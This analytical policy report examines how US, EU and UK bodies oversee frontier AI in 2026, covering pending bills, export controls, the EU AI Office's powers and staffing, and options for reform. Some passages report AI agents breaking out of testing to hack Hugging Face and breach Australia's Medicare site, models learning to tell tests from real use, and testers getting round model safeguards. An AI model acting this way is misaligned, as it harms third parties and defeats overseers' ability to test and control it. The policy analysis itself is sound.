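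So far the federal courts seem to be coping with the volume of cases. The total civil caseload rose by only 2.9%, and the additional cases filed without lawyers average about 24 per quarter in each of the 94 district courts. Judges are also still sorting complaints at an early stage. It is harder to tell whether they are sorting them correctly, since a dismissal could mean that a court recognized a weak claim or that it missed a good one among many irrelevant citations. Cohen-Sasson did not measure how many hours the new complaints take.

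Courts keep their legal authority and independence, but their capacity is strained. The strain could get worse quickly because the share was still rising when the data ended. A plaintiff can start using a free chatbot today, while a court that wants AI to help with sorting has to buy it, test it and satisfy its own ethics rules. Cohen-Sasson recommends staff training and better sorting procedures over a ban on AI-written complaints, which would be hard to enforce and might shut out people with good claims.

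### Congress after Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm in April 2026 over what it might do to computer systems, including those of banks. On 27 April members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that combined more than 20 earlier AI proposals. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could let the government examine their most powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk notes that participation was voluntary and that the order explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

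Three later bills would go further. The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require AI developers to report incidents, hire independent auditors and keep assessing their models' safety. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, a week after the midterm elections.

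| Bill | Who could act | When | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | After a serious incident, which the company must report within 15 days | Order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defiance |
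| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA), with Commerce | Before release or after a major change to a model | Review the model for 30 to 60 days and recommend changes that the company must generally make |

All three would supply legal authority and access to information, which US agencies mostly lack for frontier models. But the Kill Switch Act might not have covered the breach that came just before it. The Act excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses, and the Hugging Face attack began in such a test. It also applies to systems that a company offers to others, and neither the Hugging Face attack nor the Medicare breach involved a model that OpenAI had released. Finally, a system must have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so on a plain reading a new model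 could be exempt in its first year, when people know least about it.

The FRONTIER Act looks better suited to such cases because its emergency orders extend to development and internal use (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026), but the Secretary would still have to learn of the danger in time.

The American AI Security Act shares a weakness with the 1938 drug law. If the government misses its review deadline, the company may release the model. This rule would protect companies from an agency that never decides. But if the NSA has too few reviewers, a dangerous model could reach the public with no more scrutiny than it gets now. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations cannot take over the reviews because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

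None of the three bills had become law by late November. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee on 26 November, although Lieu wanted it passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. Bills not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to start again. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas, but on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes and that she might go ahead without him.

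Congress took 26 months to act after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, so seven months is not slow by its standards. But if METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it more than triples in seven. State legislatures have been quicker. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, and that Illinois will soon require independent audits. The original FRONTIER Act could have prevented other states from passing similar laws, in exchange for one national standard.

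### The dispute over a new committee

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. In October Hakeem Jeffries, who was due to become Speaker of the House in January, had declined to rule out a special committee on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a November report by the news site Semafor that some of the Democrats about to take over existing committees were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint AI committee of both houses, but on 1 December he lost the party leadership to Chuck Schumer, who had not stated a position.

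IBM's older divisions similarly feared that the personal computer would take their sales. A committee chair's influence comes from the subjects the committee controls, and a new panel on the most prominent subject in politics would take away some of that influence. Jeffries would also need support from the chairs who object in order to pass his other legislation.

They may be right despite their self-interest, because existing committees have experienced staff, and AI affects so many subjects that a single panel might know too little about most of them. British regulators made a similar argument. The drawback is that AI bills are spread across committees. The Kill Switch Act is with the Homeland Security Committee, the American AI Security Act is with two others, and a bill to protect AI whistleblowers has been with a fourth since May 2025 without coming up for amendment. As at Kasper, there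 may be nobody responsible for how the parts fit together.

More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They plan to help write bills and to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions, using their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out why. The caucus may add competence, but it is an informal group and cannot compel a company to answer its questions.

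Congress can do part of its oversight work without passing a law, because its committees can investigate. The incoming chairs have promised many investigations, including into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Funding is growing more slowly than attention. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion, about 3% more than the year before, for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend hospitals, water systems and power grids.

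### Export controls and other old powers

While Congress debated, the executive branch used laws it already had. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Export controls restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that the White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks.

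This was a fast case of conversion. It was also hard to reconcile with the president's order of the same month, which had ruled out compulsory approval of new models. A company could conclude from the order that it was free to decide whether to release a model, and still lose access to its market.

The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or ordinary agency rule-making. Its best defence is speed, because a public consultation on whether to restrict a dangerous model could end too late to prevent harm. But the need for speed justifies the first few days better than the negotiations that followed. When an agency lifts a restriction after informal talks, outsiders have little basis for judging whether the model became safer or the company bargained well.

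Of the five requirements, independence is the one the Commerce Department meets least well. It answers to the president, who has close dealings with the industry. Lau and colleagues report that in November Trump pressed the directors of the chipmaker Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, while his Commerce Department was responsible for licensing the company's sales to China.

Export controls have also been falling behind on advanced chips, which they already covered. For some time, Chinese AI developers could get around the limits on these chips by renting access to them in overseas data centres. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address this.

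The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into AI companies. It is less involved in individual business deals than the Commerce Department, and it has long experience of making companies keep their promises. But if it relies on the consumer law it used for online privacy, it will face the same limit on fines and will find it easier to bring a case against a developer that broke a published safety commitment than against one that never made any.

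## Are specialised AI offices doing better?

Britain's equality regulator and the US Federal Trade Commission have to handle AI alongside their other work. Some governments have also set up offices that deal only with AI. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and publishes research about them. The US Department of Commerce has a small testing centre, which began under President Joe Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, by November 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

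All three employ people who know how to test frontier models, which many older regulators do not. But only the AI Office can order a company to do anything. The other two are publicly funded evaluators, so when they find a fault in a model, the company decides what to do about it.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Can demand information, order fixes, take a model off the market and fine its maker up to 3% of revenue | None over companies | None over companies |
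| Access to models | A legal right since 2 August 2026, but it took months to test Mythos | Before release, if the developer agrees | Before release, if the developer agrees |
| Competence | About 36 to 40 people in the safety unit, plus a panel of 60 outside experts | Over 100 technical staff, who write their own testing software | Scientists who test unreleased models, but no permanent director |
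| Capacity | 125 to 145 staff, about half of them on safety and compliance, paid from the Commission's budget | About $80 million a year | Up to $10 million a year |
| Independence | Part of the Commission, which also promotes AI and deals with Washington on trade | Part of a government department, and needs the companies' goodwill | Part of the Commerce Department, and reports informally to the White House |
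| Publications | Guidance and codes of practice, but few details of its inquiries | Test results, research and software | Stopped publishing its safety reports by August 2026 |

### The EU AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to investigate the makers of general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the office would normally use in order. If the office suspects that a new model could help criminals attack power grids, it can first demand the developer's documents and test results. If these don't show whether the model is dangerous, the office can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and the developer has to provide access, if necessary to the source code. If the danger is real, the office can require the developer to reduce it or to withdraw the model from the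 European market. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

The fines are smaller than many reports suggest. The often quoted ceiling of 7% of annual revenue applies to prohibited practices, such as AI systems that manipulate people in harmful ways. Makers of general-purpose models face a lower one, which the European Commission's *Article 101* page sets out. If $R$ is a company's worldwide annual revenue in millions of euros, the largest possible fine is

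$$F_{\max} = \max(0.03R,\; 15)$$

A developer with revenue of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, whereas a 7% ceiling would allow €1.4 billion. For companies with less than €500 million in revenue, the fixed sum of €15 million is the higher of the two. The same ceiling applies to a developer that refuses to hand over information or give access to a model. (Christoph gives a limit of 1% for such refusals, but the text of the Act says 3%.)

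How well a fine deters companies also depends on how likely they think it is. Suppose the €20 billion developer could save €100 million by skipping some safety work, and would pay the full €600 million if the office found out. Skipping the work would lose money on average only if the chance of getting caught were above one in six. So a small office with a high maximum fine may deter less than a larger office with a lower one.

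Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These steps protect companies from careless decisions, but they mean a fine will usually come long after the conduct it punishes. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* records that detailed rules for model tests and fine proceedings took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves.

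### Its staff and first requests

The office used the first of its powers within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while a law firm's article on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model makers, and because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the office had already sent requests to over 30 companies.

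According to Mondaq, the office sent two kinds of request. One asked the makers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other, mainly about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data. Copyright may therefore have taken up more of the office's first month than safety did. In October, according to the Swiss news report *KI-Angriffe*, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients.

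The European AI Office's safety unit has a few dozen people to assess models from some of the richest companies in the world. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit's staff at 36, and Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, was told 38. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that Virkkunen told a member of parliament in June that the unit had over 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds. For the whole office, a Commission official gave Soares a total of 145, while the office's own web page, the European Commission's *European AI Office*, gives "more than 125".

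Soares's figures also include 34 people in the compliance team. Together the two teams make up half of the office. Most of the other units promote AI in fields such as robotics and health care, so the office must both encourage and police AI. The US Atomic Energy Commission had the same two duties for nuclear power, and Congress eventually split it up. The duties probably conflict less in Brussels, because the companies the office most wants to help are European and the ones it most needs to check are American or Chinese. They would conflict more if the office had to investigate a European developer such as Mistral.

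The office may get more staff. Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that it was already expanding by 38 people, but according to Soares, the Commission has only proposed the 38 posts, and they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a Swiss policy group whose work Christoph cites, recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, more than twice the size of the two teams today. The law that postponed the rules for high-risk systems also made the office responsible for supervising AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and those that are part of very large online platforms.

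The office can get some of the expertise it lacks from outside. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent scientists, which had recently met for the first time. The panel can alert the office to a serious risk, and an alert is one of the grounds on which the office may test a model. The office has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models. Both groups often know things that a developer's paperwork leaves out.

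The office still relies mostly on paperwork. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter arguing that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. The letter's signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to check such claims, for example about how much computing power a company used or how a model performed in tests. Without that ability, the office would have full authority but little independent knowledge, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing.

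### Waiting for Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos model was an early test of the EU's access to AI models. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and by June had offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The New Indian Express reports that it took months for the EU to test the model, following US export control orders. An EU official admitted anonymously that this could happen again.

For most of that time the AI Office had no right to demand access, because its powers began only in August. It can now fine a developer for refusing, but a fine will do little to sway a company whose own government has forbidden it to comply. The office could instead keep the model off the European market, which is a serious threat to a company that wants to sell there. But a ban would do little about a model the company is not offering to the public, and someone outside Europe could still use the model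 to attack European hospitals.

This kind of delay is unusual in product safety. A foreign drug maker normally wants approval, and no government stops it from sending its trial results to EU regulators. Frontier models are different because the United States treats the most capable ones as a matter of national security. The EU's access may therefore depend on its relations with the United States as much as on the AI Act. Those relations were already strained in July, when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law and Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price".

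### The American centre

The US centre has better access to American developers than the EU does, but that access is voluntary. Its scientists examine unreleased models from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. President Trump's June order on 30-day reviews of the most powerful models did not change this, so a company can decline without breaking any rule.

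Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day that autumn to search its own records for misbehaving agents, so the full amount would have paid for less than three weeks of that search.

Members of Congress from both parties think the sum is too small. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee voted unanimously for a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. If the bill passes, Congress would still have to vote separately to provide the money. Until a bill like this passes, the administration can rename or reorganise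 the centre. Lewis found that agencies without a statute are about twice as likely to close as those with one.

The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since.

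The centre also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. In August, Congress began asking why. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cited two anonymous former government officials who said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, sees a broader shift towards treating model safety as a national security matter that the executive handles in secret, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre influence and perhaps money. They have a point, because the centre had very little of either when it operated at arm's length,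 and even an independent evaluator can make no difference if nobody in power listens to it.

The critics have the stronger case so far, mainly because the centre no longer publishes its results. If it published them before briefing the White House, or at the same time, outsiders could see whether officials had ignored or contradicted them. Without publication, outsiders cannot tell a softened finding from a good result. But the reporting arrangement does not explain why the centre stopped publishing, since Congress was asking about the missing reports months before anyone described the arrangement as recent.

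The Associated Press compares the centre with the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and uses them to set national standards. The centre has less power than that agency, and its tools are also worse, because nobody has an equivalent of the crash test for AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, gives the example of one that books a flight. Older tests check only whether it booked the right flight, so it could pass despite making a huge mistake along the way. A tester would have to read every step to notice.

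The White House has also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said in October that the government was "not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify the results. That would require people who can check an audit of a frontier model, and the centre is the obvious place to find them. By November the administration had still not said how it would monitor the voluntary safety pact that leading companies signed in September.

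### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's institute has far more money than the American centre but no more legal power. It cannot delay a release or order a repair. Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year.

The institute can still publish its findings, and these can be specific enough to be useful. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, it said that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried. This took about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later, which suggests that developers can make safeguards much stronger. But the institute could not require the developer with the weaker safeguards to improve them, as a regulator could have.

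The institute also runs the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review for governments. The report's second edition, published in February 2026, warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. This makes the institute's test results less reliable, and more money or better access will not fully solve the problem.

Because the institute has no statutory powers, it relies on others to act. Developers may fix a fault it reports to stop criminals from exploiting it. Ministers can use its findings to decide whether a new law is necessary, and other countries can learn from its methods. Britain, the EU and the US all belong to an international network that is developing shared ways to test advanced AI. This approach works best with companies that want to cooperate, which are not the companies that most need oversight.

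One argument for leaving the institute unchanged is that companies show more to a friendly tester than to an enforcer. They might answer a legal demand with lawyers and as few documents as possible. This argument has some merit, but the EU's experience suggests that legal duties need not end informal contact. Two days before the Commission gained the power to fine OpenAI and Anthropic, its officials said both companies had briefed it privately about their models' recent hacking.

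### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which was close to the kind of event that all three offices exist to prevent. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, before any of the offices had the power to punish the company. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not enforce them for another 12 days. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, called this "an uncomfortable coincidence" and complained that Europe had responded with silence.

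The Commission did at least hear about the incident early. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official who said that both companies had reported their incidents to the Commission before the public knew. Australia, by contrast, learned of the breach of its Medicare website 83 days later from an email to a public inbox. The AI Act requires makers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, and Australia had no such law. But in both cases officials depended on the company to tell them. None of the three offices monitors developers' test environments, so if OpenAI had not noticed the incident or had not reported it, they would have had to wait for the victim to find out who was responsible.

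The British and American offices could not have made OpenAI stop either. With OpenAI's permission, both could test its next model for the same behaviour. The Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic a month earlier, but those controls govern who may have a model, and an American company testing its own model in the United States is not supplying it to anyone. Congress has not filled this gap, and even the AI Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing. In July, only OpenAI's own staff and the engineers at Hugging Face could act in time.

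The EU used its powers afterwards, and slowly. The Commission sent its first requests in late August. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that in October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. By late November it had sent further questions, which according to Uuk included how many incidents there had been, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January.

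Four and a half months from disclosure to a planned investigation is not slow by the Commission's standards. Under the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, it opened its first case within months of the duties taking effect and imposed no fines in the first year. That pace may be fast enough to change how a company tests its models next year, but it is too slow to protect against an agent that can break into another company within days.

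### Does the AI Act cover testing?

Any case against OpenAI will have to deal with Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market or goes into service. Lawmakers included this exemption to protect scientific freedom, and according to the Act's introductory text, it also covers research aimed at making a product. Brando Benifei and the other lawmakers who say the Act leaves out testing can point to this wording, but the Commission still claims it can step in when a provider loses control of a model.

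Going only by the exemption's wording, the lawmakers seem to be right about a developer that has never released anything. If a start-up's first model escaped during a test, it would be hard to argue that the Act applied. The Commission has a better argument against a company that already sells advanced models in Europe, because the Act requires such a company to keep assessing and reducing the serious risks of those models, including risks from their development. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could make a similar argument by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

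It is even less clear how the Act applies to internal use. Apollo Research, which studies the safety of advanced AI, argues that a company can bring a model under the Act by using it in its own work, even if it never sells the model, but acknowledges some uncertainty about general-purpose models. OpenAI was using the agent behind the Medicare breach internally, to research medical spending. If the same thing happened to a European health service, the Commission would probably treat the work as use of the model, and the company's lawyers would argue that it was research.

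Harshvardhan Pandit, who studies AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, is less worried about testing than the lawmakers are. He points out that developers have to deal with safety risks by the time a model reaches the market, and that the EU also has laws on cybersecurity and data protection. He sees a bigger gap in liability law. The EU has shelved a plan that would have made it easier to hold AI companies responsible for harm, so if a developer sells a model that then hacks a website, "we don't know" who is responsible.

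The Court of Justice could settle what the exemption means, but only after the Commission has made a decision and a company has challenged it. In early December the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

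## What can keep an existing oversight body effective?

The EU's AI Office mainly needs staff, while Britain's AI Security Institute mainly needs legal powers, so no single reform would keep every oversight body effective.

Governments have six main options. They can pay for more staff and computing, write rules that officials can update quickly, set up a technical unit inside an old agency, use AI in oversight, let private auditors do part of the checking, or create a new agency.

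### More money, specialists and computing

A government can improve an agency's competence and capacity without changing its name, powers or procedures by paying for staff who understand AI and the computers they need to test it. This would help Britain's equality regulator, for example, which has powers it cannot afford to use. Funding can also work fairly quickly. Britain's AI institute built up its technical staff within about three years of opening.

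The United States shows how easily an effort to hire AI specialists can stall. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), federal agencies have posted more than 56,000 technical job advertisements since 2016, and a little over 1,600 of them mention AI. After President Biden ordered a hiring drive in 2023, officials expected about 250 recruits by the summer of 2024 and planned to hire 500 more over the following year. In early 2025 the new administration cut the federal workforce. Agencies can dismiss people more easily during probation, which lasts up to three years at some agencies. The cuts may therefore have removed many newly hired specialists, though Brookings could not establish how many.

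Keeping specialists matters as much as hiring them. If an agency hires $H$ specialists a year and a fraction $q$ of them leave each year, their number settles at

$$N = \frac{H}{q}$$

An agency that hires 20 people a year will end up with 100 staff if a fifth leave each year, but only 40 if half do. With two-year appointments, such as those in the US Tech Force, a government programme that recruits from industry, about half can be expected to leave each year. People on short appointments bring recent knowledge, but in an oversight body they might also be thinking about their next job at a company they are supposed to check.

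Budgets are slow too. US agencies start planning theirs a year and a half before the financial year begins, so by the end of that year they are spending according to a 30-month-old forecast. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about 20-fold in that time. Congress has put $1.25 billion into a more flexible fund for government technology, which has paid for more than 60 projects, but critics say applying takes too much paperwork.

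A regulator can also charge fees to the companies it oversees, as the FDA does, preferably at a rate set by law so that its funding does not depend on their goodwill. But funding does not give an agency the right to examine a model. Even if Congress raised the American testing centre's funding to $100 million a year, its scientists would still need each developer's permission.

### Rules that officials can update

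Under planned adaptive regulation, a legislature writes the purpose and main duties into a general law and leaves the technical detail to rules that officials can change without a new law. The law also sets dates for reviewing those rules. For example, the law might require developers to prevent serious harm, while a delegated rule defines which models the law covers and a code of practice describes acceptable tests. This approach can fix gaps in an agency's legal authority and, if the law includes reporting duties, in its access to information, without changing the agency's structure.

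The EU's AI Act already works partly like this. The Commission can change the amount of computing power above which a model counts as especially risky, and a code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. But *The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank CFG, warns that the Act itself will be difficult to amend. Lawmakers would have to pass another law to remove its exemption for research and testing.

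Xavier (2026) also recommends "if-then" triggers in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*. For example, if a model completes a certain kind of cyberattack in a test, its developer might have to get an independent review before connecting it to the internet. Officials and companies can argue about the trigger before an emergency, so that during one officials only have to check whether it has been met. Xavier's framework also includes reviews every three or six months. He has not tested the framework on a real agency.

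How often to hold reviews depends on how fast AI changes. The table shows how much METR's time horizon would grow between reviews.

| Time between reviews | Horizon doubles every 7 months | Horizon doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 5 years | 380 times | 33,000 times |

Task length is only a rough guide to danger, but the figures suggest that a five-year interval, common in other fields, would be far too long.

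Requiring a regulator to review its rules regularly doesn't guarantee that it will update them. Since 1977 the US Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on common pollutants every five years, with advice from outside scientists. The EPA has tightened its limits on fine particles several times. But it set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not tighten it until 2008, when it cut it by 90 percent. By then an environmental group had sued, and a court had ordered the agency to finish its review. Regular reviews need enough staff and someone who can enforce the deadlines.

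### The case against laws for particular technologies

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks lawmakers should mostly resist writing laws for particular technologies. He sees a recurring pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws against it. He would rely mostly on general law on contracts, fraud and compensation for harm, which judges can apply to new cases one at a time. Any changes to the law, he says, should be "rare, modest, and general".

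One of his reasons is that lawmakers cannot collect the scattered and changing knowledge they would need to write good detailed rules. Another is capture, because the largest technology companies have the most to gain from shaping the rules and the most money to spend on it. He also worries about ossification, where changing a rule can take so much procedure that agencies stop trying. They then turn to guidance and informal pressure, which are harder for the public to follow or challenge.

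The FTC's privacy cases support part of this argument. The 1938 ban on deceptive practices named no technology, and it still worked against websites sixty years later. The point about ossification also applies to planned adaptive regulation. Officials who rely on codes of practice because formal rules take too long may act quickly but with little accountability.

But general law mostly works after harm has happened, and only if someone knows about the harm. Services Australia could not have sued OpenAI over the Medicare breach during the 83 days before the agency heard of it. Even a victim who finds out may need evidence that only the developer holds.

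Dickinson's objections are much stronger against some technology-specific rules than others. Lawmakers have to guess how AI will develop if they set detailed technical standards for a licence, but much less so if they require a company to report within days that its agent has broken into someone else's computer. Reporting duties are therefore a sensible place to start, even for a government that accepts most of his case.

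### A technical unit inside the old body

An agency can put its AI specialists in a separate unit and leave final decisions with the existing departments. This resembles the ambidextrous organisation that some management researchers recommend for companies. This arrangement concentrates scarce skills instead of spreading two or three specialists across every department, and it changes very little else about the agency.

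There is little evidence about how well this works in public bodies. Xavier cites research by Bram Klievink and colleagues, who found that some public organisations kept their data specialists separate while others spread them among existing staff. Each arrangement had its own difficulties.

Small technical teams may be able to build a prototype but struggle to get other departments to use it. According to figures from Brookings, agencies' own staff and outside contractors had developed roughly equal shares of the federal AI projects not yet in use, but contractors had worked on 72% of those in full use. The difference could also arise because newer projects rely more on agency staff. Federal technologists who had expanded a pilot project often credited a supervisor who had explicitly given them room to experiment.

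An oversight body also has to decide which cases the unit sees. Suppose a drug regulator receives 300 applications a year that rely on AI, and its technical unit has time for 60. If the old departments choose the 60, they will send the ones they find confusing and keep the ones that look familiar. Some of those they keep may be the most dangerous, and the departments could misjudge them because they look familiar, as Kasper's engineers misjudged Canon's machine.

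To reduce this risk, the unit could look briefly at every application and choose its own cases. The agency head could also be required to answer the unit's objections in writing, which would make them harder to ignore. But a unit that exists only because of an internal order is still easy to close. The 2025 cuts eliminated 18F, a team of software specialists inside the US government that had helped other agencies for about ten years.

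### Overseers that use AI

In *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Vaintrob of the research group Forethought argues that the US government needs to adopt AI faster, partly to keep its oversight effective. Companies that use AI will act more quickly and in ways that are harder to follow. Without similar tools, regulators may not notice what the companies are doing. For example, securities regulators could use AI to look for early signs of market manipulation, and trade officials could use it to check compliance with export controls.

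A constant delay can become a bigger problem over time. Suppose the government's AI is always 14 months behind the companies' AI, and the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. The companies' AI can then always complete tasks four times as long as the government's can. At first that might mean four-hour tasks for the companies and one-hour tasks for the government, a difference of three hours. After another 28 months it would mean 64 hours and 16 hours, a difference of 48 hours.

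Vaintrob also thinks moving slowly now makes a reckless rush more likely later. An agency that has avoided AI for years may have to adopt it within weeks during a crisis, with no time for testing and no experienced staff. She recommends simpler purchasing rules, higher pay for technical staff and better-organised government data. She also suggests preparing teams of experts who could join the government at short notice if the rush happens anyway.

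Government use of AI has grown quickly since she wrote. Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reports a Gallup survey from the last quarter of 2025 in which 43% of American public employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 28% in mid-2024 and 17% in mid-2023. The private-sector figure was 41%, although private employees were more likely to use AI several times a week (25% against 21%).

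Federal agencies reported over 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than in 2024. Brookings cautions that clearer reporting instructions probably explain some of the increase. Large agencies accounted for 76% of the total. The 11 small agencies that took part together reported only 60 uses, and a small oversight body is likely to have similarly few.

The Gallup figures suggest that the gap Vaintrob expected to widen has nearly closed for office work, but they are weak evidence about oversight. A civil servant who drafts emails with a chatbot counts as an AI user in the survey, but may be no better at finding faults in a company's records. Public employees were also less likely to say that their organisation had a clear plan for AI (37% against 53%).

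The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers, has used AI in its own oversight work for about ten years. In IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*, FINRA's technology chief, Steve Randich, says it uses AI to search enormous amounts of trading data for signs of fraud and to summarise thousands of complaints. He says the aim is to do more with the same number of staff. This is FINRA's own account of its success, and Randich gives no figures for how much more misconduct it catches.

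A hypothetical example shows how much AI could help. Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 reports a year, of which 50 hide a serious fault, and its staff can read 500. If they choose at random, they will find two or three of the 50. Now suppose an AI tool flags 80% of the reports that hide a serious fault and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 538 reports, 40 of which hide a serious fault. If the staff read 500 of the flagged reports, they will find about 37 of the 50.

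The other ten faulty reports are among nearly 9,500 that nobody plans to read. If staff check 500 of those at random, they will probably find one of the ten at most, so they could easily believe that the tool misses nothing. They would learn more by adding some reports with known faults and counting how many the tool catches. They would need to repeat this test, because companies may learn to write reports that the tool passes.

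AI tools therefore add capacity and help staff make sense of information the agency already has. The main objection, which Vaintrob takes seriously, is that the tools make the agency dependent on AI companies. Suppliers could use their position to influence policy or escape scrutiny, and someone might shape a system's behaviour without officials noticing. An agency can reduce the risk by using models from at least two suppliers, keeping a version that runs on its own computers, and making sure some staff can still do the work by hand.

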